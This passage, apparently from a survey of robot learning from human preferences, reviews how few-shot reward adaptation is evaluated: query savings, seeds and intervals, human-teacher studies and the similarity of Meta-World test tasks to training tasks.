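Savings from different papers can't be ranked by their size. *Preference VLM* (2025), which starts from a model trained on images and language, reports matching or exceeding PEBBLE on five Meta-World tasks with half the comparisons. A method that reports a twentyfold saving isn't necessarily ten times better, because a twofold saving over a baseline that uses few comparisons can leave a person fewer questions to answer than a twentyfold saving over one that uses far more. The absolute number of comparisons should always accompany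 the ratio.

### Why reward accuracy is not enough

Training a policy takes far longer than training a reward model, so an evaluator can save time by testing the reward model alone. One way is to set aside some labelled comparisons from the new task and count how many the model predicts correctly. The result is useful, but a high score doesn't establish that a robot trained on the model will succeed.

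Suppose the set has 1,000 comparisons about closing a window. In 950 of them, the better segment is the one with the gripper nearer the handle. In the other 50, the gripper is on the handle in both segments and only the window's position differs. A reward model that scores segments only by how near the gripper is to the handle gets the 950 right and is at chance on the rest, for an accuracy of about 97.5%. A policy trained on it would move the gripper to the handle and hold it there without closing the window.

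The held-out comparisons also come from behaviour recorded in advance, while a policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The policy may reach states that rarely appear in the recorded data, and a few overrated states can be enough to ruin it. But errors about states the robot never visits do no harm.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* supports this experimentally. Common ways of choosing questions often selected segments unlike anything the current policy was doing. Answers to those questions may improve the reward model across all states but contribute little to the policy's next improvement. When the researchers drew 20% or 50% of QPA's questions from all stored behaviour instead of recent behaviour, performance on walking and running tasks declined.

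A reward model that exactly matches the true reward function also has that function's flaws, so a policy trained on it may still fail at the task. On Meta-World's Door Open task, the method in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) earned the highest total reward of those compared but had a relatively low success rate. The paper attributes this to an imprecise reward function that a policy can exploit.

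The 95% agreement in Hejna and Sadigh's stopping rule is weaker evidence still, because it is measured on answers the model has just trained on. Accuracy on new comparisons is most useful for finding out why a policy failed. If accuracy is low on segments from the policy's recent behaviour, the reward model is a likely cause.

### Seeds, intervals and curves

A high success rate is uncertain when it comes from only a few seeds. If a method solves a task in all five training runs, its true chance of solving it in a new run could still be as low as 55%, at one-sided 95% confidence. This lower bound rises to 74% for ten successes out of ten and 86% for twenty out of twenty.

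Two studies of statistical practice differ on how many runs an evaluation needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends stratified bootstrap intervals. To compute one, the evaluator randomly draws runs with replacement from each task's runs, calculates the overall score, and repeats this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting scores. A check against 200 runs of one method showed that these intervals were good with as few as 10 runs per task but too narrow with 3.

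*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends more runs. In its example on a single small task, four kinds of interval based on 10 runs were too optimistic and did not contain the average estimated from 250 runs. Accurate bootstrap intervals required about 20 runs, and an accurate average required about 30. The two recommendations are compatible because the first method has more runs in total when it combines several tasks. Estimating query savings for individual tasks requires the larger number of runs.

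Bootstrap intervals also fail when every run succeeds, because each redrawn set scores 100% and the interval has zero width. For tasks with near-perfect results, the evaluator should use the exact limits above or add seeds.

The 2021 study proposes summarising results across tasks with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Lee and colleagues used it in *B-Pref* and McLean and colleagues used it for Meta-World+, both with ten runs and 95% intervals. It limits the influence of a few outlying runs, but it can also hide failure on a whole task, which a test of transfer should reveal. Suppose a method is run five times on each of six tasks, and every run succeeds on five tasks and fails on the sixth. The five failed runs all fall in the lowest quarter, so the interquartile mean is 100%, while the ordinary mean is 83%. The results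 for each task therefore have to appear beside the summary.

The shaded bands around learning curves also need a label. *SURF* shades the standard deviation, *Preference VLM* the standard error and *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* a 95% confidence interval, all with five runs. If five success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, these bands extend 20, 9 and 25 points, respectively, on either side of the average. A reader who compares graphs by eye could easily take the narrower standard-error band as a sign of a more reliable method.

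An evaluator should report the saving with its own interval. To compute it, the evaluator can resample the runs at every budget, find the smallest budget at which each method reaches the target, and take the ratio of those budgets. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range for the saving. If the baseline misses the target at its largest budget in some of the resampled sets, those ratios are only lower limits, and the evaluator should report "at least 16", for example, instead of inventing an upper limit.

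Evaluations should plot success against both comparisons and time steps, as Hejna and Sadigh do. Their main graphs use time steps, so they can include SAC, which uses no comparisons, and show how the policy improves after the teacher's last answer. Their other graphs show success against the number of comparisons the teacher has answered, but end soon after the last one, before some policies have finished learning. The QPA graphs mark the last answer with a vertical line, which lets a reader see on a single time-step graph how much of the improvement came afterward.

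## Testing with real people

An oracle teacher answered every question in the experiments that showed the 20-fold saving. Hejna and Sadigh also tested their method with people, on a much smaller scale, and other researchers have collected human answers for related methods. These tests reveal problems that tests with an oracle cannot, but they involve few people, most of whom already knew the field.

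### One expert on four tasks

In the main human test, one expert who was familiar with learning from preferences and with both benchmarks taught four tasks in a fixed order: point mass, reacher, Window Close and Door Close. On each task, the expert trained four policies in parallel on one computer, two with the few-shot method and two with PEBBLE.

| Task | Questions per policy | Feedback sessions | Practice steps between sessions | Time until the last answer, all four policies | Time per question, at most |
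|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 36 | 6 | 20,000 | 22 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Reacher | 48 | 6 | 20,000 | 28 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Window Close | 64 | 8 | 10,000 | 45 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Door Close | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 hour | 9 seconds |

The times are approximate and include waiting while the policies trained, so dividing them by the number of questions gives only an upper limit on how long the expert took to answer each one. That limit is compatible with the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed.

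On point mass and reacher, the few-shot policies earned more reward than PEBBLE's. On Window Close, PEBBLE couldn't solve the task from the expert's answers. Hejna and Sadigh describe their result as the first use of this kind of learning to teach complex manipulation with real human feedback.

The Door Close result was less clear-cut, because PEBBLE made real progress there. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because a robot can slam the door without grasping the handle, whereas their pretrained reward model encouraged it to grasp the handle first. They list this among the method's limitations, as a case where pretraining kept the reward model too close to what it had already learned.

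These results come from two training runs per method, which is too few to estimate reliability well. Even if both runs succeed, the true chance of success in a new run could be as low as 22%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

### Questions that people couldn't answer

Replacing the oracle with a person exposed a problem with choosing questions by disagreement. The two segments in a pair often looked identical to a person. For example, the arm's joints might differ slightly, which is enough for an oracle to choose between the segments, but a person would have to guess.

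For the tests with people, Hejna and Sadigh let participants skip questions, chose more of the questions at random, and trained the policy for longer between feedback sessions. In the Meta-World tests with the expert, half of all questions were random and the gap between sessions was 10,000 time steps, twice as long as with the oracle. They lengthened the gap so that the robot could collect more behaviour under the current reward model, because some of the answers used to train that model might be wrong.

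Skipped questions counted towards the budget, which is the right choice because a person has to watch both segments before deciding to skip. If someone skips 16 of 64 questions, reporting only the 48 answers leaves out a quarter of the questions they looked at. It also favours methods that produce unanswerable questions, since those questions wouldn't count towards the budget.

The changes make it hard to tell how much the expert's mistakes reduced performance. The human runs had a different teacher, different questions and longer gaps. They also used fewer questions, with 64 on Window Close and 100 on Door Close instead of 200 on each. Hejna and Sadigh's list of feedback schedules includes no simulated run with the human settings. Such a run would need no human time and would separate the effect of human answers from that of the new schedule.

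The few-shot method's questions were also easier to answer than PEBBLE's. On the Meta-World tasks, the expert skipped fewer of them and agreed with the ground-truth reward more often. Near the end of training on Window Close, for instance, the few-shot method's question compared a closed window with an open one, while PEBBLE's compared two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that the pretrained reward model leads the robot to objects early, so the robot's attempts differ in ways a person can see.

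An oracle test misses this benefit because every question is equally easy for an oracle. But the benefit also means that the two methods learned from answers of different quality, so some of the few-shot method's advantage may come from the expert's better answers rather than from what the pretrained weights contain. This doesn't matter if the goal is just a working robot, but an evaluator studying transfer should report label agreement and skips separately for each method.

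### Four users on reacher

Hejna and Sadigh compared four users on reacher to see how much results vary between people. Each user trained one policy with the few-shot method and one with PEBBLE, giving 48 answers per policy. Hejna and Sadigh describe three of the users as additional users familiar with learning for robotics, so the fourth was probably the expert from the main test.

The few-shot method did better for all four users. If the methods were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 16. The users found the two methods' questions about equally difficult, so easier questions are less likely to explain the few-shot method's advantage here than on the Meta-World tasks.

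Performance began to decline once label agreement fell below 75%. This figure is a useful warning but too uncertain to be a general threshold. It comes from only four few-shot policies, so one or two of them largely determine where the decline appears to start. The agreement rates are also uncertain. A user who matches the oracle on 36 of 48 answers has an observed rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 85%.

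Wrong answers make the reward model worse, but a poor policy may also lead to more wrong answers by producing segments that are harder to compare. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could record agreement in each feedback session and check whether it falls before or after performance does.

Reacher is also an easy test of tolerance for errors, because its reward depends only on the distance to a goal and the answers have to locate just one point. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Button Press, even a 10% error rate in the simulated teacher's answers made PEBBLE perform slightly worse. For longer tasks, 75% agreement may not be enough, because the reward has more parts to get wrong.

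### Comparing paths on a drawing

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE, their method for inferring a task description, with human answers on three families of running tasks. They ran each family 20 times with ten questions per run, for 600 questions in total. They refer to "the human participant" without giving the person's background.

| Task family | Total reward with human answers |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, forwards or backwards | 1,734.3 ± 10.3 |
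| Ant, forwards or backwards | 931.1 ± 38.0 |
| Ant, any direction | 644.8 ± 63.2 |

The participant made errors on 6.2% of the questions, compared with 20% for the simulated teacher in the main experiment, and ANOLE performed better as a result. If the errors were independent, only about 2% of ten-question runs would contain more than two, so the participant rarely exceeded the number of errors that ANOLE is designed to tolerate. The test therefore shows that ANOLE works with accurate human answers, but provides little evidence of how well it tolerates inaccurate ones. Ren and colleagues report no human results for the other ways of choosing questions, so the test can't show whether ANOLE's questions suit people better.

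The error rate was probably low because the questions were simple. The participant saw the robot's path drawn in two dimensions, with an arrow showing the assigned goal direction, instead of watching the robot run. HalfCheetah moves along a single line, so its drawing used the other axis for time.

To answer, the participant only had to see which path went further in the direction of the arrow. Suppose the arrow points along (0.6, 0.8), one path ends 3 units to the right and 1 up, and the other ends 2 to the right and 3 up. The first path covers $3\times0.6+1\times0.8=2.6$ units along the arrow and the second covers $2\times0.6+3\times0.8=3.6$, so the second is better, which a person can see without calculating.

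Robot video is harder to judge. Someone watching an arm open a drawer has to see whether the gripper is holding the handle, estimate distances from one camera angle and decide how much a clumsy approach matters. Ren and colleagues' drawing removes these difficulties because it shows the robot's location, taken from the simulator's state, and leaves out its body. The assigned arrow also removes any uncertainty about what the person wants. The 6.2% is therefore an error rate for reading a diagram, and an evaluator shouldn't use it as the error rate for teaching a robot from video.

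### Human answers in newer studies

Research from 2025 and 2026 includes more human labels, but much of it doesn't test adaptation to a new task. Xu and Zhu do study adaptation to new tasks in their POEM paper. They mention human preference queries in the abstract but don't say there whether people answered them in the experiments, so the abstract alone isn't evidence of a human test.

Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY against a baseline, OPRL, on a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. CLARIFY favours questions with a clear answer, while OPRL picks questions by disagreement. The researchers labelled the comparisons themselves, giving 100 labels in each of three runs per method. Each segment lasted 1.5 seconds.

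| Measure | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward per episode | 421 ± 52 | 266 ± 34 |
| Questions the labellers could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Label agreement on those questions | 87% | 67% |

Even people who knew the task well disagreed with the ground-truth reward on a third of the OPRL questions they chose to answer. If errors are independent of the question, an answer that is right 87% of the time carries at most 0.44 bits, and one that is right 67% of the time carries at most 0.08. Most of the effort labellers spent on OPRL's questions was therefore wasted. These measured agreement rates support Hejna and Sadigh's observation about disagreement.

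The human test also checks Mu and colleagues' simulated teacher, which skips comparisons between segments with similar rewards. On the same walking task, with the skip rate set to 0.5, that teacher could answer 47% of CLARIFY's questions but only 16% of OPRL's. The human labellers answered 63% and 53%. The simulated teacher put the two methods in the same order as the labellers did, but the gap was about three times as large, apparently because people answer many close questions that the program skips. The labellers' lower agreement on OPRL's questions suggests that they often answered when they should have skipped.

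The labellers' instructions make the agreement figures harder to interpret. Labellers were to choose the more stable robot. If stability was equal, they were to choose the faster or smoother one, and then the more upright one. The instructions explicitly linked these steps to parts of the reward function, which probably raised agreement. However, the reward function combines the parts into a single number instead of ranking them. If one robot is slightly steadier and the other is much faster, a labeller following the instructions picks the steadier one, while the oracle may pick the faster one. Some disagreements may therefore occur because labellers correctly followed a different rule.

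Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, relied even less on a fixed rule. Their annotators watched two full videos of a robot's attempts side by side and judged them on several criteria, such as speed, carefulness or hygiene, instead of choosing an overall winner. For the task of putting toast on a plate, the annotators wrote their own criteria and used 41 different labels over 295 pairs of videos.

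The toast task shows why an overall preference can be hard to give. In one attempt, the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it might use the spatula properly but drop the toast. An annotator who has to choose the better attempt may decide differently each time, even though each fault is easy to judge on its own.

Torne and colleagues also gave the baselines human labels. One baseline learned from overall preferences on the same number of video pairs as the full method. Another received roughly as many labels as the full method, which meant showing annotators about five times as many pairs for the toast task. In 20 trials per method on a physical robot, the full method succeeded at the toast task 70% of the time, compared with 0% for the first baseline and 10% for the second. Imitating the original demonstrations without any preferences succeeded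 15% of the time. Human labels of overall preference therefore gave no measurable benefit on this task, even with about 1,500 of them.

In the study, collecting labels on several criteria was about 1.85 times as fast per label as collecting overall preferences, because annotators watched each pair of videos once and answered several questions about it. But with five labels per pair, each pair would take about $5/1.85=2.7$ times as long. Since the method takes less time per label but more time per pair, the time a person spends is a fairer measure than the number of labels or pairs.

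People's standards can also change during training. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotators first looked at whether each fold happened at all. Once it could fold reliably, they looked at wrinkles and the final alignment. Hejna and Sadigh's method fits one reward model to every answer given so far, which assumes the person applies the same standard throughout.

Torne and colleagues don't say how many annotators took part or who they were, though they credit three co-authors with collecting data and preferences. They trained each task's reward model on labels for that task, so the experiments don't test whether labels from earlier tasks reduce the number needed for a new one. The same is true of CLARIFY.

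### A physical robot with a simulated teacher

Testing on real hardware is separate from testing with real people. Hejna and Sadigh trained policies in simulation, then ran them on a physical Franka Panda arm. The table gives the policies' average final distances from the goal, along with the reported spread.

| Task | Goal | Few-shot | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | First | 6.1 ± 4.1 cm | 10.5 ± 5.6 cm |
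| Reaching | Second | 5.6 ± 0.9 cm | 12.9 ± 6.7 cm |
| Block pushing | First | 18.8 ± 17.5 cm | 28.0 ± 6.5 cm |
| Block pushing | Second | 5.6 ± 3.5 cm | 17.3 ± 9.7 cm |

The answers almost certainly came from a simulated teacher. Hejna and Sadigh say they pretrained the reward models on artificial queries, but they don't say directly who answered during adaptation. Their table of feedback schedules labels the four human tests "Human" but not the two Panda tests. The number of questions also suggests a simulated teacher. Block pushing used 2,000 questions per policy. With two goals, two methods and two runs of each, a person would have had to answer 16,000 questions, which would take 13 to 22 hours at the contractors' pace.

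The physical test measures how well the policies work outside simulation, where there can be errors in locating the block. Two cameras tracked a marker on the block. Hejna and Sadigh found that the second pushing goal was much easier with either method, probably because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table. They note that human feedback could reduce the need for such equipment, since nobody would have to measure the quantities in a reward function. This test doesn't show that reduction, because the pushing policy itself needed the block's position.

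The tests described here cover different parts of the problem.

| Test | Who answered | Robot | New task for adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh, Window Close and Door Close | One expert | Simulated | New kind of task |
| Hejna and Sadigh, point mass and reacher | One expert on point mass, four users on reacher | Simulated | New goal |
| Hejna and Sadigh, Panda arm | Simulated teacher, by inference | Physical | New goal |
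| Ren and colleagues | Apparently one person | Simulated | New direction in one family, one of only two directions in the others |
| Mu and colleagues | The paper's authors | Simulated | None |
| Torne and colleagues | Annotators, probably including authors | Physical | None |

None of these tests had a person teach a physical robot a held-out task. For new kinds of task, the human evidence comes from one expert who trained four few-shot policies, two on each of two Meta-World tasks. The expert saw at most 328 questions while training them.

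### What an adequate study needs

A better study would recruit participants who have never worked on robot learning. Hejna and Sadigh's users all had relevant experience, and Mu and colleagues labelled their own experiments. Experts may know which details affect the reward and what a segment is supposed to show. Untrained people need a short explanation and some practice questions, but the instructions shouldn't list the terms of the reward function.

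Participants also need their own goals. In Hejna and Sadigh's point mass test, the expert could see the goal on the screen and chose the segment that ended closer to it. This tests whether a person can judge distance, which a program could also do. A more realistic study would let each participant decide how the robot should close a door or where it should leave a block. Participants would write down their decisions before training, and the method would never receive them.

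When real people answer the questions, there is no ground-truth reward for calculating label agreement. The evaluator can estimate their error rate by repeating some questions later with the segments swapped. If a person makes independent errors at rate $e$, the two answers match with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, so a match rate of 82% implies an error rate of 10%. This estimate is too low if people repeat the same mistakes. At the end, participants should judge videos of the final policies without knowing which method produced them.

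The number of participants matters more than the number of answers from each. Suppose every participant teaches both methods, and the difference in success rate between the methods varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the average difference is then ±32 points with four people and ±9 points with 20. Each person should also train at least two policies per method. With only one, as on reacher, a difference between users may be due to chance in training. A second run needs new answers because the questions depend on what the robot has done.

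For every question, the software should record the time from the start of the clips to the answer or skip. Hejna and Sadigh couldn't separate answering time from waiting time, so their figures of 22 minutes to an hour show that the procedure is practical but not how much work it saves. Skips should count towards both the budget and the total time.

Finally, people need to answer questions for the baseline too, both at the same budget and at larger ones. Hejna and Sadigh gave PEBBLE the same number of human-answered questions as their own method, which shows an advantage at equal effort. They didn't test how many more questions PEBBLE would have needed with a person, so the factor of 20 hasn't been tested with people. Twenty times the human budget on Window Close is 1,280 questions, which would take 64 to 107 minutes at the contractors' pace. That is fewer than the thousands of questions they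 say nobody could sensibly be expected to answer. If each of 20 participants trained two policies per method with 64 questions per policy, and one more PEBBLE policy with 1,280, the study would need about 26 to 43 hours of answering in total.

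## How much the test tasks resemble the training tasks

Pretraining helped in nearly all of these tests, whether a program or a person answered the questions. How well this result generalizes to very different tasks depends on how closely the test tasks resembled the training tasks. Comparing the two lists of tasks gives a first indication.

### Pairing the tasks

The table pairs each test task with the most similar of the ten training tasks in standard ML10. A match counts as close if both tasks use the same kind of object in a similar way, even if the direction or end point differs.

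| Test task | Test set | Nearest training task | Main difference | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | Both | Close drawer | Direction | Close |
| Door Close | Both | Open door | Direction | Close |
| Sweep Into | Both | Sweep | Where the puck ends up | Close |
| Place on shelf | Standard ML10 | Pick and place | A shelf to place the object on | Looser |
| Pull lever | Standard ML10 | Open door | The object and the movement | Distant |
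| Window Close | Altered split | Open window | Direction | Close |
| Button Press | Altered split | Press button from above | The side the gripper presses from | Close |
| Door Unlock | Altered split | Open door | A lock to turn instead of a door to swing | Distant |

Three of the five test tasks in standard ML10 closely match a training task, compared with five of the six in Hejna and Sadigh's altered split. Their split omits the shelf and lever tasks, the two standard test tasks without a close match. Assuming they kept the standard ten training tasks, the change made the test tasks more similar to the training tasks, though nothing suggests that they meant to make the test easier.

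A random choice of training tasks would produce far fewer matches. Each of the six test tasks has at least one close counterpart among Meta-World's other 44 tasks. For example, Door Unlock's counterpart is locking the door. If the ten training tasks were drawn at random from those 44, each counterpart would have a 23% chance of being included, so probably only one or two of the six test tasks would have a match. Much of the difference arises because Yu and colleagues deliberately chose related tasks for ML10.

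ML45 has more training tasks, but its test tasks don't resemble them any more closely. Locking and unlocking a door are near mirror images, but ML45 holds out both, so a model can't train on one to prepare for the other. Inserting the hand into a hole resembles reaching, and picking from a bin resembles picking and placing. Closing a box by fitting a lid onto it has no obvious counterpart in training.

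### Similar objects, opposite rewards

A test task can closely resemble a training task but reward the opposite outcome. For example, the drawer-opening reward described earlier gives up to 5 points for how close the gripper is to the handle and up to 5 for how far the drawer is open. A mirror-image reward for closing the drawer would keep the gripper points but replace the opening points with 5 minus their value.

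| Comparison | Segment | Gripper | Opening | Reward for opening | Reward for closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in practice | A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| | B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Later in practice | A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| | B | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

Both rewards prefer segment A in the early comparison, because the segments differ mainly in the gripper's position, but they disagree in the later one. A reward model that had learned only the reward for closing drawers would therefore predict many early answers on Drawer Open correctly, then get later ones wrong. To adapt, it would have to reverse the part of the reward about the drawer and keep the part about the gripper. This requires much less learning than starting from nothing, but more than recognising a task it has already seen.

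The results on the altered split don't simply track how closely each test task matches a training task. The few-shot method equalled SAC on Door Unlock, which has no close match, and fell short only on Button Press, which has a close match and had the same budget. If similarity to a single training task explained everything, the opposite should have happened. But two tasks can't settle the matter, because Button Press may have been harder for other reasons.

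### What could carry over from pretraining

At least four things could reduce the number of answers a pretrained model needs, and some would be more useful than others outside the benchmark. For example, someone who owns the same robot arm might want it to hang a mug on a hook.

Meta-World's tasks share an arm and an observation layout, so a pretrained model has already learned what the numbers in an observation mean and how large they usually are. This would help with the mug too, if the robot's cameras could supply the mug's position in the simulator's format for objects.

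Meta-World's version 2 reward functions share many parts, so a model pretrained on ten of them may learn how the designers usually award partial credit, such as how quickly the reward rises as the gripper approaches an object. On the test task, the oracle teacher answers according to another function by the same designers. What the model learned in pretraining would therefore help on most Meta-World tasks, but much less with the mug, because the mug's owner doesn't judge by the designers' formula. Savings measured with an oracle teacher could be larger than those a user would see.

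The robot may learn a general habit from the training tasks, such as moving to the object, because most tabletop tasks start with the gripper approaching something. Hejna and Sadigh think this habit also made their method's questions easier for the expert. If the new task were hanging a mug, the habit would bring the gripper to the mug, but the owner's answers would still have to teach the robot how to hang it. The habit could also be harmful if the robot had to keep away from something, such as a full glass beside the mug.

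**Reusable knowledge of how objects and goals relate.** A reward model might learn that reward depends on how far any object is from where it should end up. It would then need a few answers about the mug only to identify where the mug should go. Hejna and Sadigh seem to have something like this in mind when they argue that most tasks' rewards are "non-trivial compositions of other tasks". This knowledge would be the most valuable to a user, but it is the hardest to demonstrate. On Drawer Open, for example, a model could do well without it by combining the first three with a reversed preference about the drawer's position.

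All four are part of the same pretrained weights. The advantage over PEBBLE shows that at least one of them helped, but separating their effects takes further control experiments.

### When pretraining gets in the way

In the test with a person, Door Close showed how a similar training task can teach an unnecessary step. The gripper has to grasp the handle to open a door but can close it with a push. The pretrained reward still encouraged the arm to grasp the handle before closing the door. Hejna and Sadigh call this over-regularisation, meaning that pretraining limited how far the new answers could change the model.

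The explanation is plausible, and if opening a door was among the training tasks, it is the obvious source of the habit. But the few-shot method matched SAC on this task when it had 200 comparisons from an oracle teacher instead of 100 from the expert, so more answers or more accurate ones may remove the limitation.

Hejna and Sadigh also expect training from scratch to do better than adaptation on a task far from the training tasks. To see why, suppose the reward has a single weight, which starts at 1 in the pretrained model and at 0 in an untrained model.

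| Correct weight for the new task | Distance from pretrained start | Distance from untrained start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 |

Pretraining gives the better start only when the correct weight is above 0.5. Below that, its query saving could drop under 1, meaning the pretrained model needs more answers than the untrained one. A real reward model has many thousands of weights, and a new task can resemble the old ones in some respects but not others. Like earlier tasks, the mug task involves approaching an object, but its final movement onto the hook is new.

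Training from scratch with the same number of simulated answers did not beat pretraining in any of the six Meta-World tests. The expectation that pretraining becomes a disadvantage when a task is different enough therefore rests on reasoning about the method, and the experiments don't show how different the task must be.

### Testing a reward model on a close relative

More recently, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models predict preferences on a held-out task, without any new comparisons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* adds a short reason to each answer, such as "keeps a firm grasp while steering toward the goal". Its method, ReCouPLe, uses the reasons to learn which features of a segment matter, so that a reason learned on one task can help on another.

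A trained network turns each segment into a vector $\phi$, and an existing language model turns the task description and the reason into vectors $\theta$ and $\psi$. The segment's reward is the product $\phi^\top\theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel$$

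Training pushes the network to explain the answer through $\phi_\parallel$, the part of $\phi$ along the reason. For example, let $\psi=(1,0)$ and $\theta=(1,1)$, with $\phi=(3,1)$ for the preferred segment and $\phi=(1,2)$ for the other. The parts along the reason contribute 3 and 1 to the two rewards, which agrees with the answer, and the remainders contribute 1 and 2. A strict version of ReCouPLe, called EC, pushes the remainders to contribute equally. A looser version, IC, encourages the reason to account for more of the difference between the segments than the remainder does.

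Hwang and colleagues trained on three Meta-World tasks: pushing an object (Push), pushing it with a wall in the way (Push-Wall), and picking and placing it with a wall in the way (Pick-Place-Wall). They tested on picking and placing without the wall (Pick-Place). Each training task had 2,000 comparisons with reasons. The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher reward to the preferred segment, averaged over three seeds.

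| Method | Push | Push-Wall | Pick-Place-Wall | Pick-Place, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons without reasons | 87.3% | 89.3% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 87.0% | 90.0% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 86.3% | 84.3% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% |

A low score on a test task is hard to interpret without the score on the most similar training task. The held-out task Pick-Place is the training task Pick-Place-Wall with the wall removed. On Pick-Place, the model trained without reasons did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The same model reached only 57.7% on Pick-Place-Wall, so it had learned little that it could transfer. ReCouPLe-EC did slightly better on Pick-Place than on Pick-Place-Wall.

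Hwang and colleagues chose the tasks so that Pick-Place relates to Pick-Place-Wall as Push relates to Push-Wall, so the transfer test measures whether the model can recombine familiar parts. Training with reasons improved transfer by 8 to 12 percentage points over training without them, but an accuracy of 66.3% is still modest for such a similar task.

The experiment also can't rule out a shared reward pattern as the cause. A program used the benchmark's total reward to choose the answers and that reward's components, such as grasping, lifting and avoiding the wall, to choose the reasons. The more a component favoured the preferred segment, the more likely the program was to give it as the reason. People might give reasons that match no component, or leave out the one that mattered most.

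These results also don't show how well few-shot adaptation would work, because the model received a written description of Pick-Place but no new answers about it. A model trained with MAML to adapt could start at 55% and still reach a high accuracy after 50 comparisons, but the experiment didn't test this.

Using a different simulator, Hwang and colleagues showed how test data that resembles the training data can hide what a reward model has learned. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The table gives the accuracy on the picking task, where the reward models took images as input.

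| Reward model | Same colours as in training | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on picking only | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Trained on all four tasks | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| ReCouPLe-EC, trained on all four tasks | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on picking had evidently learned to follow colour instead of size, but its accuracy with the original colours didn't reveal this. Training on tasks with conflicting colours reduced the problem, and adding reasons almost removed it. A Meta-World test task that closely resembles a training task could hide shortcuts in the same way, because the cue the model wrongly relies on may still be present.

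### What policies can do on held-out tasks

More experiments have tested whether policies transfer to new kinds of task than whether reward models do. Meta-reinforcement learning methods such as RL² adapt a policy within a few episodes using the numerical rewards it receives, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about reward models that learn from comparisons.

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested a method called MetaBFM on ML45. It combines standard meta-learning with a model that learns many behaviours without information about which are useful. On a new task, MetaBFM can use the rewards directly, as a standard meta-learned policy does, or it can fit a vector $z$ so that $\phi(s)^\top z$ approximates the reward in state $s$, then use the behaviour it has learned for $z$.

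MetaBFM performed about as well as standard meta-learning on the 45 training tasks. On the five held-out tasks, it failed in both modes. When it inferred the reward, its success rate stayed near zero at every setting tried. The Meta-World results come from a single training run, but a different random seed seems unlikely to turn near-zero success on all five tasks into a good result.

Grigsby and colleagues then replaced the reward in all 50 environments, including the five held-out ones, with a reward for moving the gripper to a hidden point. They chose only points near places the gripper had already visited while exploring. When it inferred the reward, MetaBFM could adapt to this new goal, and it kept improving well beyond the two episodes per task used in training. The method could therefore handle a new reward when the behaviour it required was familiar, but it couldn't perform the held-out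 tasks themselves.

Standard meta-learning showed a similar limit on a simulated two-legged walker. After training only on a reward for walking, the policy failed when the reward was for walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch. MetaBFM did better on these three tasks when it inferred the reward from experience.

### Why a failed policy doesn't mean a failed reward model

Door Unlock is in both ML45's test set and Hejna and Sadigh's. MetaBFM had almost no success on it, but a new policy trained with Hejna and Sadigh's adapted reward model matched SAC. The two experiments used different simulated arms and amounts of practice, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that a policy's failure to adapt to a task in a few episodes doesn't mean a reward model would fail on it too.

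A reward model only has to score better attempts above worse ones. To turn a lock, a policy also has to bring the gripper to it at a suitable angle and apply force in the right direction. If a task has five steps and the policy completes each with probability 0.8, it completes the whole task 33% of the time. Hejna and Sadigh likewise argue that adapting a reward is easier than adapting a policy.

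MetaBFM and few-shot reward adaptation also learn from different evidence. If MetaBFM's arm never turns the lock, the rewards it receives provide little information about the value of turning it. In few-shot reward adaptation, the policy keeps practising between question sessions, so the teacher can eventually compare attempts that move the lock. MetaBFM's failure could also come partly from estimating the reward poorly, because its formula may not fit a new kind of task. Grigsby and colleagues don't separate this cause from missing behaviours.

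### Better scores on held-out tasks

Other policies do much better on the same splits. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report in *METTA* success rates above 50% on the held-out tasks of both ML10 and ML45, averaged over five seeds. METTA updates a memory during each episode and stores summaries of earlier episodes. The best scores in Yu and colleagues' original tests were below 40% on both splits. In Meta-World+, McLean and colleagues found no statistically significant differences on either split between MAML with either version of the rewards and RL² with version 2.

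METTA's scores can't be compared directly with MetaBFM's, because Najar and colleagues gave the policy the goal's coordinates on ML10 and ML45, while Grigsby and colleagues hid them. When the policy has the coordinates, it mainly has to identify the kind of task. Najar and colleagues found that switching off memory updates within episodes hardly changed performance on ML10, but greatly reduced success in the first test episode on a pushing task with a hidden goal.

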